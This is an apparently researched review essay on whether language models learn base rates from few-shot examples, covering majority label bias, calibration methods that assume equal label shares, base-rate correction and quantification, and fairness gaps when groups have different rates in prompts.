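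Gupta and colleagues blame the models' errors mainly on their initial preference for heads rather than on how they update. That is plausible for the first few flips but less convincing for the error after 100, because a preference that three flips can shift substantially should have almost disappeared by then. A short memory would explain the remaining error better. With a γ of 0.88, estimates for a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, however long the sequence, compared with about 4 for estimates that weighted all 100 flips equally.

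Size made little difference in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. The larger models followed a stated bias no better than the smaller ones. All of them improved when shown more coin flips, but the 12-billion-parameter model mostly had larger errors than the smaller models.

The amount of attention a model gave to a group of flips also had almost no correlation with the quality of its estimate, so attention weights alone are a poor guide to how well a model has learned a rate. This doesn't refute Yu and Ananiadou's account, because that account is about which label gets the attention, not whether more attention gives better estimates.

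### The comparison with people

People tend to learn rates better from cases than from descriptions, and the coin experiment partly supports the idea that models do too. The support is only partial because a coin provides no individual evidence that competes with the rate. Judging a person is harder because it requires using the base rate even after reading a description that points the other way.

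In the professor problem, GPT-4o used the stated rate perfectly until the description fitted a stereotype. A test without stereotypes would have missed this. The coin experiment has no personal descriptions, so it could likewise miss a failure to use a rate shown through examples when there is a vivid description. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares how 20 models choose between gambles when they get stated odds and when they get a history of outcomes, but it has the same limitation because gambles have no personal descriptions.

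A better test would show the professor problem's base rate through examples. One prompt might contain 20 randomly drawn professors, 15 of them computer scientists, and another might contain 20 with only 5 computer scientists. A reader with no other information about the rate would estimate it at 16/22 from the first prompt and 6/22 from the second, so the odds that the next professor is a computer scientist should be about seven times as high with the first prompt. If the models' odds changed by much less when the description fitted a stereotype, they would be neglecting a base rate shown through examples too.

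Even this test wouldn't match the original exactly, because labelled descriptions also give the model information about what computer scientists are like. To avoid this, researchers could use labels without descriptions in the examples, as in the coin experiment, and describe only the new professor.

### Is majority label bias an error?

Zhao and colleagues had a good practical reason to treat majority label bias as an error to remove, since their test sentences were evenly split between labels and GPT-3 became less accurate when it followed an uneven mix of examples. But nothing in the prompt indicated that the split was even, so the bias can also be read as the model learning the base rate from its examples, as a good statistician would from a random sample. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) takes this view and treats each example as a Bayesian update to the model's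 estimate of how common each label is.

The same behaviour can score well or badly, depending on the accuracy measure. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) had models check steps of reasoning after seeing 128 to 1,024 examples, of which 66% to 95% were correct. Most of the new steps were also correct, so a model that always answered "correct" would have had high ordinary accuracy but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

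Whether a model should follow the mix of examples depends on whether they are sampled or arranged. To investigate the separate question of whether it is learning a base rate, researchers can change the prompt and see how the answers change.

#### The order of the examples

The order of a random sample carries no information about the base rate, so reshuffling the examples should not change the answers of a model that has learned the rate, but it changed GPT-3's. After seeing three positive examples and one negative one, someone with no other information should estimate that 4/6, or 67%, of sentences are positive, but GPT-3 labeled nearly all of them negative.

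Liu found an even more extreme result with eight examples. When all eight had the label that was wrong for the new case, accuracy was 0%. Replacing the last example with one that had the right label raised accuracy to 100%, but replacing the first one the same way had no effect. Either replacement should have lowered the estimated share of the wrong label from 90% to 80%.

#### Cases with strong evidence

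A different base rate should change the answer in borderline cases but not in clear ones. Liu tested this with easy questions, such as whether something that barks and fetches sticks is a dog or a cat. After eight examples labelled "cat", a reader with no other information would estimate that 90% of cases are cats. The right answer would still be "dog", because dogs are far more than nine times as likely as cats to bark and fetch sticks.

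Yet with such one-sided examples, all six models got at most 12% of the answers right. The clearest case is Qwen3-8B, which got 86% right with balanced examples and 0% with eight wrong labels. It still got 42% with seven wrong labels out of eight, so the eighth wrong label had a much larger effect than a change in the estimated rate from 80% to 90% can explain. The model may have treated the task as just answering "cat", which would be a reasonable inference from some prompts but isn't an estimate of a base rate.

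Liu also uses the models' internal activity to argue against the Bayesian reading. In Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers favoured the right answer almost every time, but later layers overrode it. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the right answer and discard it. This is less persuasive than the behavioural results, because a model that follows Bayes' rule could also process the evidence first and apply the base rate afterwards. Its middle layers would then favour "dog", and its later layers might correctly change the answer. The change is wrong here because a 90% base rate isn't strong enough to justify it.

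#### Skews in both directions

A model that learns the base rate should respond to both unusually high and unusually low rates. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B judge whether another model had correctly answered questions about videos. The judge saw four examples, each with a yes or no verdict, and the answers it had to judge stayed the same throughout.

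| Verdicts in the examples | Accepted, first dataset | Accepted, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58% | 64% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (two sets) | 55% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86% | 83% |
| Human judges | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Extra "yes" examples made the judge much more lenient, but extra "no" examples didn't make it stricter. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to say "yes", so the "no" examples first had to offset that tendency. Their own figures don't fit this explanation very well, since the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of the four tests with balanced examples.

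The one-sided result counts against base-rate learning, but not conclusively. Each skew had only one set of examples, and the set with three "yes" verdicts also had a different mix of question types. The probabilities may also have changed symmetrically even though the labels did not, if many answers were just below the threshold for acceptance and few were just above it. Ahmad and colleagues didn't record the probabilities, which would show whether this happened.

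#### What would settle it for larger models

In small models, majority label bias clearly includes effects that no base rate could justify, such as the effect of example order. It may also include some real learning, as the coin-flip results suggest. The balance could differ in larger models, though the answers of commercial ones also followed the prompt's mix of labels in a 2025 study of medical images.

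One way to test whether a model estimates the base rate or merely repeats common labels would be to change the number of examples and keep their proportions fixed. With no other information, a reader should estimate a rate of 67% after three positives in four examples and 75% after 75 in 100, because the larger sample is more reliable. We would not expect the estimates of a model that repeats common labels to differ in this way.

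The test suggested earlier, which describes the same examples once as a random sample and once as a hand-picked set, would help here too. If the model followed the mix of examples only when they were described as random, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the base rate from them.

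## Calibration methods and the base rate they assume

Researchers who saw majority label bias as a fault soon developed calibration methods to remove it. Most of these methods assume that every label is equally common. They can make a model much more accurate when that is true, but otherwise they remove correct information about the base rate along with the bias.

The term "calibration" is confusing here because it usually means making a model's confidence match its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues, whose method the later ones build on, note that their goal is different, and compare it to zeroing a set of scales before weighing anything. A model can therefore be calibrated in their sense and still give probabilities that don't match its accuracy.

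### How the methods work

Each method measures how strongly the model leans towards each label, then divides by that lean.

Contextual calibration, the method of Zhao and colleagues, measures the lean by giving the model nothing to judge. The prompt keeps its examples, but a meaningless input such as "N/A" replaces the new case. After two examples of film reviews, one positive and one negative, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. Zhao and colleagues consider 50% the ideal answer, so they divide each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A" and choose the label with the larger result. (In practice they average over three meaningless inputs.)

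With two labels, this comes down to dividing one set of odds by another:

corrected odds = odds for the case / odds for the meaningless input

The odds for "N/A" are 0.618/0.382, or 1.62. If the model gives a review a 60% chance of being positive, the correction lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.93 and the probability to 48%, which changes the review's label to negative.

For any number of labels, the formula is

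corrected p(label) ∝ p(label | case) / r(label)

where r(label) is the reference, the model's measured lean towards that label, and ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The other methods mainly differ in how they get r.

**Domain-context calibration** uses random words from the task's own texts. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) argue that calibrating with "N/A" misses any label bias that comes from the subject matter. They draw 20 strings of random words, each as long as an average text in the task, and average the model's label probabilities over them. When the task was to label tweets "hate" or "neutral", GPT-J showed no preference on random English words but gave "hate" a probability of 95% on random words from the tweets.

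The two labels were almost equally common among those tweets, so the 95% was clearly an error. Fei and colleagues' other example is less clearly an error. They suggest a model will lean towards "sick" over "healthy" when it reads medical descriptions, because such texts are mostly about people with health problems. But if most of the people in the notes really are ill, that lean partly reflects a correct base rate.

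**Batch calibration** uses real cases without their labels. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that meaningless inputs can create a bias of their own. For example, when a model is asked whether a sentence answers a question and both texts are "N/A", it tends to say yes because the two match. They therefore set r(label) to the label's average probability over a batch of the cases the model has to judge. About ten cases were enough for good results.

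**Generative calibration** (*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning*, 2023) has the model continue the prompt with 100 invented inputs, such as new film reviews, and sets r(label) to the label's average probability over them. This estimates the model's label marginal, the share of each label it would produce if it wrote both the inputs and their labels.

The same paper has good evidence that this kind of bias towards one label is often the main problem. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL typically scored a positive review higher than a negative one more than 95% of the time, whatever the mix and order of the examples. The labels it assigned were much less accurate, and their accuracy varied a lot with the prompt. Like GPT-3, the model could tell positive reviews from negative ones but chose one label too often.

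### Erasing a true base rate

Suppose a model judges loan applicants perfectly. It gives an applicant with a missed payment a 31% chance of default. It gives an applicant with an empty file a 10% chance, because 10% of applicants default and an empty file contains no evidence. Contextual calibration treats any answer other than 50% for the empty file as an error.

The odds of default are 4 to 9 for the applicant and 1 to 9 for the empty file. Dividing the first by the second gives 4 to 1, or 80%, which is right for a population in which half of all applicants default. With a threshold of 50%, the lender now refuses a loan that it would have made without this calibration.

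Batch calibration uses real cases, but it also turns 31% into 80%, because a perfect model's probabilities average out to the base rate. The model gives 31% to the 19.5% of applicants who have a missed payment and 5% to the rest, which averages 10%. Generative calibration also turns 31% into 80% if the applicants that the model invents resemble the real ones.

In log odds, the lean that these methods measure has two parts:

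log reference odds = unjustified lean + log odds of the base rate

Part of the model's lean toward a label is unjustified and comes from things like the order of the examples or how common the label word is in ordinary text. The other part is justified because it reflects how common the label is among the cases being judged. Dividing by the reference removes both parts, since within a single prompt they have the same effect on every case. If the labels are equally common, the justified part is zero, so removing it does no harm.

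Dividing by a 10% reference gives the same labels as keeping the original probabilities and lowering the threshold from 50% to 10%. That threshold is right for a lender that loses nine times as much from a bad loan as from a lost customer. But a lender should choose its threshold based on those costs, and contextual calibration would apply the 10% threshold whatever they were.

### Measured gains

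All four methods produced large gains on the models of their time.

| Method | Source of the reference | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | "N/A" and similar inputs | Up to 30 points of accuracy (GPT-3) |
| Domain-context | Random words from the task | Macro-F1 up 20% on average for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3 |
| Batch | Unlabelled real cases | Average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% (PaLM 2-S) and from 75.2% to 81.1% (PaLM 2-L) |
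| Generative | Cases the model writes | Up to 27 points of macro-F1, across 12 models |

These figures come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that the unjustified lean was often large enough to be worth removing.

The gains also depended on the data. The assumption that labels are equally common is correct for Zhao and colleagues' film reviews, which were evenly split, and nearly correct for their news dataset, which had four topics of about equal size. Batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy on three of 13 tasks. The two largest falls, of about three points each, were on tasks with uneven labels that ask whether two sentences mean the same thing. About two thirds of the pairs match in one of these datasets, and a little over a third match in the other.

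Unequal labels can't be the whole explanation, because batch calibration improved the smaller PaLM 2-S on the same two tasks. The smaller model's bias may have caused more error than the assumption that replaced it. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version that uses labelled cases to set the strength of the correction. It raised PaLM 2-S from 68.6% to 74.3% on the first of the two tasks, but added only about one point on average across all 13 tasks.

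### Measures that reward an even split

The other reason few people noticed the problem is that widely used measures of success, such as macro-F1, also assume that labels are equally common. Fei and colleagues and the generative calibration paper both used macro-F1.

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, proposed measuring label bias directly, with two numbers:

- The bias score is the distance between the model's average label probabilities and an even split. They compute the average separately for the cases with each true label and then weight those averages equally. With two labels, the score is how far the resulting probability is from 50%.
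- The relative standard deviation, or RSD, is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy on each label, divided by its overall accuracy. It is zero if the model is equally accurate on every label.

The perfect loan model shows how these measures behave when the labels are not equally common. The table assumes 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 default, and a threshold of 50%.

| | Correct probabilities | After dividing by the reference |
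|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 0 | 195 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 82.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 72.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 47% | 65% |
| Bias score (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0 |
| RSD (lower is better) | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The correction causes 75 more wrong decisions and makes every probability wrong, yet the other four measures all improve. A researcher who looked only at those four would conclude that calibration had fixed a badly biased model.

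The measures are still useful where an even split is a sensible target. In a multiple-choice test, for example, there is usually no reason for the answer to be A more often than B. Reif and Schwartz found considerable bias on 18 tasks of this kind, and true base rates are unlikely to explain it.

Reif and Schwartz tested ten open models on 279 tasks, a much broader test than those in the original papers. Contextual calibration gave little or no improvement, and it made instruction-tuned models *more* biased. Domain-context calibration helped when there were few examples, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models given eight or more examples. They suspect this is because "N/A" and strings of random words are too unlike the text used to tune these models.

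The paper's own method, leave-one-out calibration, uses the examples already in the prompt as its reference. It removes each example in turn, has the model judge it using the remaining ones, and averages the results with equal weight for each label. With 8 or 16 examples, it clearly beat both older methods, but its target is still an even split between labels.

### Putting the right base rate back

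The repair is to multiply the corrected odds by the odds of the outcome in the target population:

final odds = (odds for the case / reference odds) × target odds

If 3% of the lender's applicants default, the target odds are 3 to 97. The applicant with the missed payment had corrected odds of 4, so the final odds are 12 to 97, a probability of 11%. If 10% default instead, the formula returns the original 31%.

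It also keeps the useful part of calibration, which is removing the model's bias toward a label word. Suppose the word "default" makes the model triple everyone's odds, so that it gives this applicant 57% and the empty file 25%. Dividing the applicant's odds by the empty file's (4/3 by 1/3) gives 4 again, and multiplying by the base-rate odds of 1/9 gives the correct 31%.

In *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023) get the reference by averaging over unlabelled cases, as in batch calibration, and then multiply by each label's share of the task. They show that contextual calibration is a special case in which the unlabelled cases are meaningless inputs and all labels have equal shares.

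A simple average is an approximation, however, because it depends on both the batch and the model. If the perfect model for a population with a 10% default rate were applied to a batch in which half the applicants default, its probabilities would average 15%, not 10%. Estienne and colleagues therefore also offer a version that repeats the correction until each label's average corrected probability over the batch equals its known share. This version gave the same results as fitting the correction to labelled data, and a few dozen cases were enough.

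In *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets*, Tian, Glaser and colleagues (2020) prove that replacing the old base rate with the new one gives the most accurate labels possible, provided that the original probabilities are right and only the base rate has changed. Real models don't have perfect probabilities, and the full correction can then be too strong or too weak. They add an exponent, λ:

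final odds = original odds × (target odds / original base-rate odds)^λ

A λ of 1 applies the full correction and a λ of 0 applies none. Tian and colleagues choose the value that works best on a set of labelled cases. If the original base rate was 50%, λ equals a, the weight on the base rate in the regression test, so a λ below 1 is deliberate base-rate neglect. This neglect can be justified when the model's probabilities are unreliable, but only labelled cases can show that it is. Tian and colleagues tested the method on image models, so the best values for language models may be quite different.

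### Estimating the rate from unlabelled cases

All of this requires knowing the target rate. A lender new to a town may have thousands of applications but no outcomes yet. Machine-learning researchers use the term "quantification" for estimating the rate from cases without known outcomes. Moreo reviews the main methods.

Classifying every case and counting the positives can greatly overestimate the base rate. Suppose the lender flags everyone with a missed payment, and 3% of applicants in the new town will default. If 60% of the defaulters and 15% of the other applicants have missed a payment, the lender flags 16.35% of applicants, which is more than five times the true default rate.

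Adjusted counting corrects for this, using the flag's known error rates:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here it gives (16.35 − 15)/(60 − 15), which is exactly 3%.

A second method, from 2002, starts with a guess at the base rate, corrects every applicant's probability to match, takes the average as the new rate, and repeats. Starting from 10%, the loan model's estimate falls to 9.2%, then 8.5%, and eventually settles at 3%. Moreo reports that this method performs extremely well, although it needs well-calibrated probabilities to start from.

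#### When the estimate fails

Both methods can be very imprecise if the evidence is weak or the outcome is rare. With 200 applicants, the share flagged would typically be off by 2.6 percentage points. Dividing by 0.45 increases the error to about 6 points, when the rate being estimated is only 3%. Small mistakes about the flag also matter, since a lender that believes the false positive rate is 16% instead of 15% would estimate 0.8% instead of 3%. Finding out what happened to 200 randomly chosen applicants would give a typical error of only 1.2 points, so a modest number of known outcomes is as useful as a much larger amount of unlabelled data.

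The generative calibration paper found this instability in practice. It tried both methods instead of assuming an even split, using texts written by the model in place of labelled data. The estimates were so erratic that the models often did worse than with no correction, especially on tasks with many labels. The paper went back to assuming that all labels are equally common, and names this as its main limitation.

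Adjusted counting assumes label shift, meaning that the base rate has changed but defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. It can give the wrong rate, however much data it has, under covariate shift, where the mix of files changes but the chance of default for each kind of file doesn't. Suppose that an advertising campaign attracts more people with missed payments, who now make up 30% of applicants, and that each still has a 31% chance of default. The true default rate is then 12.7%, but adjusted counting estimates it at 33%.

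The lender could not detect the mistake from the loan files, because a 30% share of missed payments is consistent with either kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the model's original probabilities were already right, and correcting them would make them less accurate. To tell which shift occurred, the lender has to know why its applicants changed or wait for some loan outcomes.

### Methods since 2025

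Newer methods rely less on a fixed, even split, usually because they learn the correction from labelled cases. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* points out that one correction can't suit every case if each prompt contains different examples. Its method measures how improbable each example's label was under the model, and trains a small network to turn the sequence of measurements into a correction. This raised average performance by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. The network learns from real labels, so it should pick up the base rate of its training cases. That is better than assuming 50%, but the rate may still be wrong for the target population.

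*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) argues more broadly that correcting a model's base rate isn't enough when the model consistently misreads the evidence. For example, if a model ranks defaulters as lower risk than repayers, correcting its base rate can't help because the ranking stays the same.

A test on computer logs suggests that calibration can fail to correct a model's skew even when the base rate it assumes is right. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small, decide whether short stretches of log showed a fault. Half of the logs did, which matches the even split that the calibration methods assume. The paper counted a setup as lopsided if the model flagged fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the logs. Of 24 setups, 11 were lopsided with no correction, 10 with contextual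 calibration and 12 with batch calibration.

Choosing three similar past cases, with their labels, for each new log worked much better. None of the eight setups that did this was lopsided before correction, and contextual calibration made two of them lopsided. But the test set was evenly split, so these results don't show whether similar cases would also help a model find the right base rate when faults are rare, as they usually are in working systems.

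*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) aims for calibration in the usual sense, where predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Its tool, CalibFormer, compares a model's predictions for the examples in the prompt with their true labels, and uses the mismatches to adjust the model's confidence in new cases. After training on 3 models and 10 tasks, it reduced calibration errors on models and tasks outside its training set, though it sometimes made an already well-calibrated model slightly worse. However, examples chosen so that half are defaulters are a misleading sample for this adjustment too.

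### Choosing examples for a prompt

Someone writing a few-shot prompt for loans can either draw the examples at random from the target population or balance them and correct the probabilities afterwards.

Random examples are simpler, and they give the model an unbiased estimate of the base rate. The prompt should describe them as a random sample, and users should not combine them with a method that assumes an even split. They work best when both outcomes are fairly common. With a default rate of 3%, a random set of ten has no defaulters 74% of the time, so the model usually has no example of one. One-sided sets can also do harm, though in 197 two-label tasks with eight examples, Reif and Schwartz found that an uneven mix did little harm until at least seven of the eight had the same label.

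For a rare outcome, balanced examples are therefore probably the better choice. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) offers some support from TabPFN, a model that classifies the rows of a table after seeing labelled rows. TabPFN's probabilities were well calibrated when the labelled rows were balanced, and leaned further towards the majority as the rows became less balanced. Language models may not follow this pattern as closely.

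Correcting a model's answers afterward can introduce an error if the model hasn't adopted the 50% rate of its examples. Datta and Prahallad's prompt, for example, was split evenly between clients who defaulted and clients who didn't, although the actual default rate was 22.1%. If a model adopted the 50% rate, multiplying its odds of default by 22.1/77.9 would correct its answers, turning 50% into 22%. But if the model ignored the split and already answered 22% from its general knowledge of credit cards, the same multiplication would count the base rate twice and give 7%.

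Measuring the lean, as in the repeated version of Estienne and colleagues' method, is safer. The lender runs the prompt on a random batch of real applicants, then multiplies everyone's odds of default by the single factor that makes the average probability equal the known default rate. A few dozen applicants may be enough, and the lender doesn't need to know whether they repaid. The factor is valid only for that prompt, because changing the examples, their order or the wording can change the lean. The lender also needs the model's probabilities, not just an answer of "repaid" or "default".

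## When groups have different base rates

The correction at the end of the last section multiplies every applicant's odds by the same factor, which is not enough if the applicants come from groups with different base rates. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants, and 20% default in one and 40% in the other. The overall rate is 30%, and a model that uses it for everyone gives any applicant with a missed payment a 63% chance of default. The correct figures are 50% in the first group and 73% in the second.

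A prompt can teach a model a base rate for each group, just as it can teach an overall one. If 4 of 10 men in the examples defaulted and only 2 of 10 women, a reader with no other information would estimate 42% for the next man and 25% for the next woman. But even if the true rate is 30% for both sexes, random samples of ten men and ten women will differ by two or more defaulters about 46% of the time, so a prompt can suggest a difference that doesn't exist.

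### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial models pick up such differences. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether skin lesions were malignant in patients with light or dark skin, and to detect a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on chest X-rays of men and women. Within each task the true rate was the same for both groups, about 25% for malignant lesions and 50% for collapsed lungs. Each example consisted of an image, a question and the right answer, so a model could learn about the groups only by recognising them in the images.

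The first experiment varied the share of positive cases among the examples and kept their number fixed. The share of test images that the models called positive rose almost in a straight line with it. The exceptions were two X-ray results where every example was positive. (Xu and colleagues left Claude out of this X-ray test because it declined to answer too often.)

In the second experiment, the number of examples stayed fixed while the difference between the groups' positive rates increased. For most combinations of model and task, the gap between the predictions for the two groups increased too. It reached about 30 percentage points for skin tone but only about 10 for sex.

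Xu and colleagues suspect that the gaps differ because the models recognise skin tone more easily than sex. Without any examples, all three models identified skin tone very accurately. They identified a patient's sex from an X-ray better than chance, but generally much less accurately than skin tone, even with up to 50 examples. If the explanation is right, models will become more susceptible to skewed base rates as they get better at recognising groups. The explanation is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in their base rates and kind of image, so comparing them isn't enough to establish it. A direct test would be to write the patient's sex next to each X-ray and see whether the gap grows.

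Following the group rates made the predictions worse because the rates didn't differ between groups in the test images. As with the overall mix, this isn't necessarily a mistake, since a reader who assumed the examples were a random sample would have done the same.

The third experiment is harder to explain as learning a base rate, because both groups had the same rate in the prompt. GPT-4o showed almost no gap without examples, but with them it predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin. The size of that gap is uncertain, since the test set had 52 images per group and 10 points is about five images. Without examples, Gemini had a gap of about 20 points in the same direction, and examples reduced it a little. On the X-rays, neither model had much of a gap with or without examples.

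Examples in the prompt also raised GPT-4o's F1 score for patients with dark skin and lowered it for patients with light skin, whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or both. The F1 score is high when a model finds most of the malignant lesions and raises few false alarms. So matching the base rates in a prompt is not enough to make a model treat two groups alike, and Xu and colleagues recommend checking its performance on each group separately.

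### An early test on census income

Two measures of the gap between groups recur in this research:

- **Demographic parity** holds when both groups get the positive label equally often.
- **Equalised odds** holds when both groups have the same true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome who get the positive label) and the same false positive rate (the share of people without the outcome who get it).

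*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used both to test GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4. The models read descriptions of people from the 1994 US census and predicted who earned more than $50,000. Each prompt had 32 examples, the most that would fit. In the three versions of the prompt, the share of high earners was 0, 50 or 100 percentage points higher among the men than among the women. In the test set of 200 people, the two shares were equal. In the table, the equalised odds gap is the larger of the gaps in the two rates.

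| | No difference in the examples | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, accuracy | 61.5% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-3.5, demographic parity gap | 3 points | 3 points | 12 points |
| GPT-3.5, equalised odds gap | 6 points | 6 points | 20 points |
| GPT-4, accuracy | 72% | 78.5% | 79% |
| GPT-4, demographic parity gap | 10 points | 11 points | 28 points |
| GPT-4, equalised odds gap | 12 points | 14 points | 34 points |

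Wang and colleagues conclude that 32 skewed examples are very effective at making predictions less fair, but the table supports this only for the most extreme prompt. A 50-point difference between the shares of men and women in the examples who were high earners had almost no effect. At 100 points, every man is a high earner and no woman is, which is closer to a rule than a base rate. Both models also became more accurate as the examples became more skewed, even though sex didn't help predict income in this test set. This suggests that the examples changed in other ways too.

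A true difference in base rates can affect the two measures very differently, as a second experiment shows. The rate of high earners in the test set was 50 points higher for men, but the rates in the examples were equal. With no examples, GPT-4's demographic parity gap was 71 points. With 32 examples it was 30, and accuracy had fallen from 85.5% to 75%. Wang and colleagues count the smaller gap as fairer, although a judge who made no errors would have had a gap of 50 points. Equalised odds doesn't have this problem, because a judge who makes no errors has no gap. On that measure, GPT-4's gap fell from 95 points to 13.

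### Do models learn a separate rate for each group?

The cleanest evidence that models can track a separate base rate for each group comes from a task in which they write records instead of judging people. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) had four open models invent census records after seeing between 20 and 80 examples (*In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*). They varied the share of high earners among the women in the examples and held the men's share at 50%. The share of high earners among the invented women rose steadily with the share in the examples, while the men's stayed near 50%. The women's share also followed the examples more closely when there were 80 of them than when there were 20, as we would expect if the models were estimating a rate. The experiment doesn't show whether the same models would use these rates when judging a particular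 woman.

Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, had models judge people, using the most similar people of the same sex as examples. They set the share of positive examples separately for women and men. On the census data, Llama 3 8B predicted high incomes for women more often as the women's share rose, and eventually more often than for men. This is more a case of majority label bias applied twice, once for each sex, than of learning two group rates, since no prompt contained both sexes. The trend disappeared when the examples were random people instead of similar ones.

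The method can nearly equalise how often the model predicts a high income for each group, but it doesn't necessarily equalise the groups' error rates. On newer census data from New York, Mistral 7B initially predicted a high income for one sex 0.86 times as often as for the other, and the best mix of examples raised this ratio to 0.99. The equalised odds ratio, which compares error rates, worsened from 0.89 to 0.59. Cherepanova and colleagues chose the best of 36 mixes partly by the gap between the groups on the test data, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new people.

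#### Choosing examples by group and outcome

In *Strategic Demonstration Selection*, Hu, Liu and Du tried a simpler approach, which was to take the examples from the disadvantaged group. Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, tested five models on the census data and on credit card defaults, and report that this narrows the gap between groups without reducing accuracy. For GPT-3.5 on the census data, however, most of the improvement came from having examples at all:

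| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 22 points |
| Both sexes, half high earners | 73% | 17 points |
| Only women, half high earners | 73% | 16 points |
| Only women, all with the same income label | 72% | 16 points |

The last two rows are evidence against the idea that GPT-3.5 learned women's base rate from these prompts, because the gap is the same whether the examples show a rate of 50% or an extreme one. But when Hu and colleagues changed every "female" to "male" in a set of examples about women, and changed nothing else, the gap grew from 14 points to 23. Some of what looks like learning from the examples may therefore be a response to which group the prompt mentions.

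Results on ordinary text are less encouraging. *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues, 2023) tested models on guessing occupations from biographies, judging the mood of tweets and detecting offensive posts. Adding random examples usually made the models more accurate but widened the gap between groups about 60% of the time. No way of choosing examples helped consistently, and taking them all from the same group as the person being judged was the least successful.

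#### Flipping the labels

A more drastic way to close the gap is to mislabel the examples. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, put 50 random examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and reversed every label, so that high earners appeared as low earners. On the census data, the difference between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 48 points with no examples to 4 points with the reversed labels, but accuracy also fell sharply.

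Flipping the labels in the examples reverses both the group base rates and the evidence about individuals. If fewer women than men have high incomes, the flipped labels show the opposite, which offsets the model's expectation that men earn more. But they also pair university degrees and long hours with low incomes, so the model learns the wrong relationship between these facts and income. Liu and colleagues see the smaller gap as further evidence of a bias from training. The gap could also have shrunk because the predictions got worse, since a model that uses no information about people has no gap either. In the same paper, GPT-3.5 rated almost every applicant in a German loan dataset a good risk. The gap between men and women was close to zero, and the model was right about half the time.

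Leaving the person's sex out of the description gives better evidence of a bias from training. With no examples in the prompt, this reduced the difference in true positive rates from 48 points to 27. The rest of the gap probably remained because other facts in the census records, such as whether someone is a husband or a wife, reveal the person's sex.

### Evaluations from 2026

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compared prompted language models with conventional statistical models on income, reoffending and credit card default data. It tested eight ways of reducing the gap between groups for each kind of model. On average, the statistical methods had gaps about half as large and were also more accurate.

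On the reoffending data, GPT-4o mini with no examples and the uncorrected statistical models were both right about 64% of the time. But the rate at which GPT-4o mini predicted that someone would *not* reoffend differed between racial groups by 61 percentage points, compared with 29 for the statistical models. Prompts with equal numbers of each race and outcome reduced GPT-4o mini's gap only to 55 points, while randomly chosen examples reduced it to 39.

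Newer models had the same problem on the income data. With no examples, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, nearly matching the uncorrected statistical models' 85%. But its true positive rates for men and women differed by 32 percentage points, compared with 10 for the statistical models. The statistical models had learned from about 80% of the records, so they had much better information about both groups than any prompt could give.

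Li and colleagues also explain why earlier papers had better results. Those papers often used test sets with equal numbers of each group and outcome, whereas in the real income data men are much more likely than women to be high earners. Moving from a balanced test set to a realistic one more than doubled the demographic parity gap. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because perfect predictions would have no gap on the balanced set but a substantial one on the realistic set. But the gap in true positive rates also grew, by about 50%, and perfect predictions would have no such gap on either set.

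A gap of zero can also be a bad sign in very small models. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, tested three models with one or two billion parameters and no instruction tuning. On a balanced set of census records, Gemma 3 1B was right exactly half the time without examples and had no racial gap, as would happen if it gave everyone the same label. Four examples, one for each combination of race and income, raised its accuracy to 66% and produced a demographic parity gap of 8 points. Both races had the same rate of high earners in the prompt, so a difference in those rates can't have caused the gap. Tenorio and colleagues found that the choice of examples affected the gaps more than the choice of model did.

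### Pseudocontingency

People sometimes infer a link between a group and an outcome from two base rates alone. If most people they see belong to one group, and most people they see do well, they conclude that members of that group do better. Psychologists call this a pseudocontingency.

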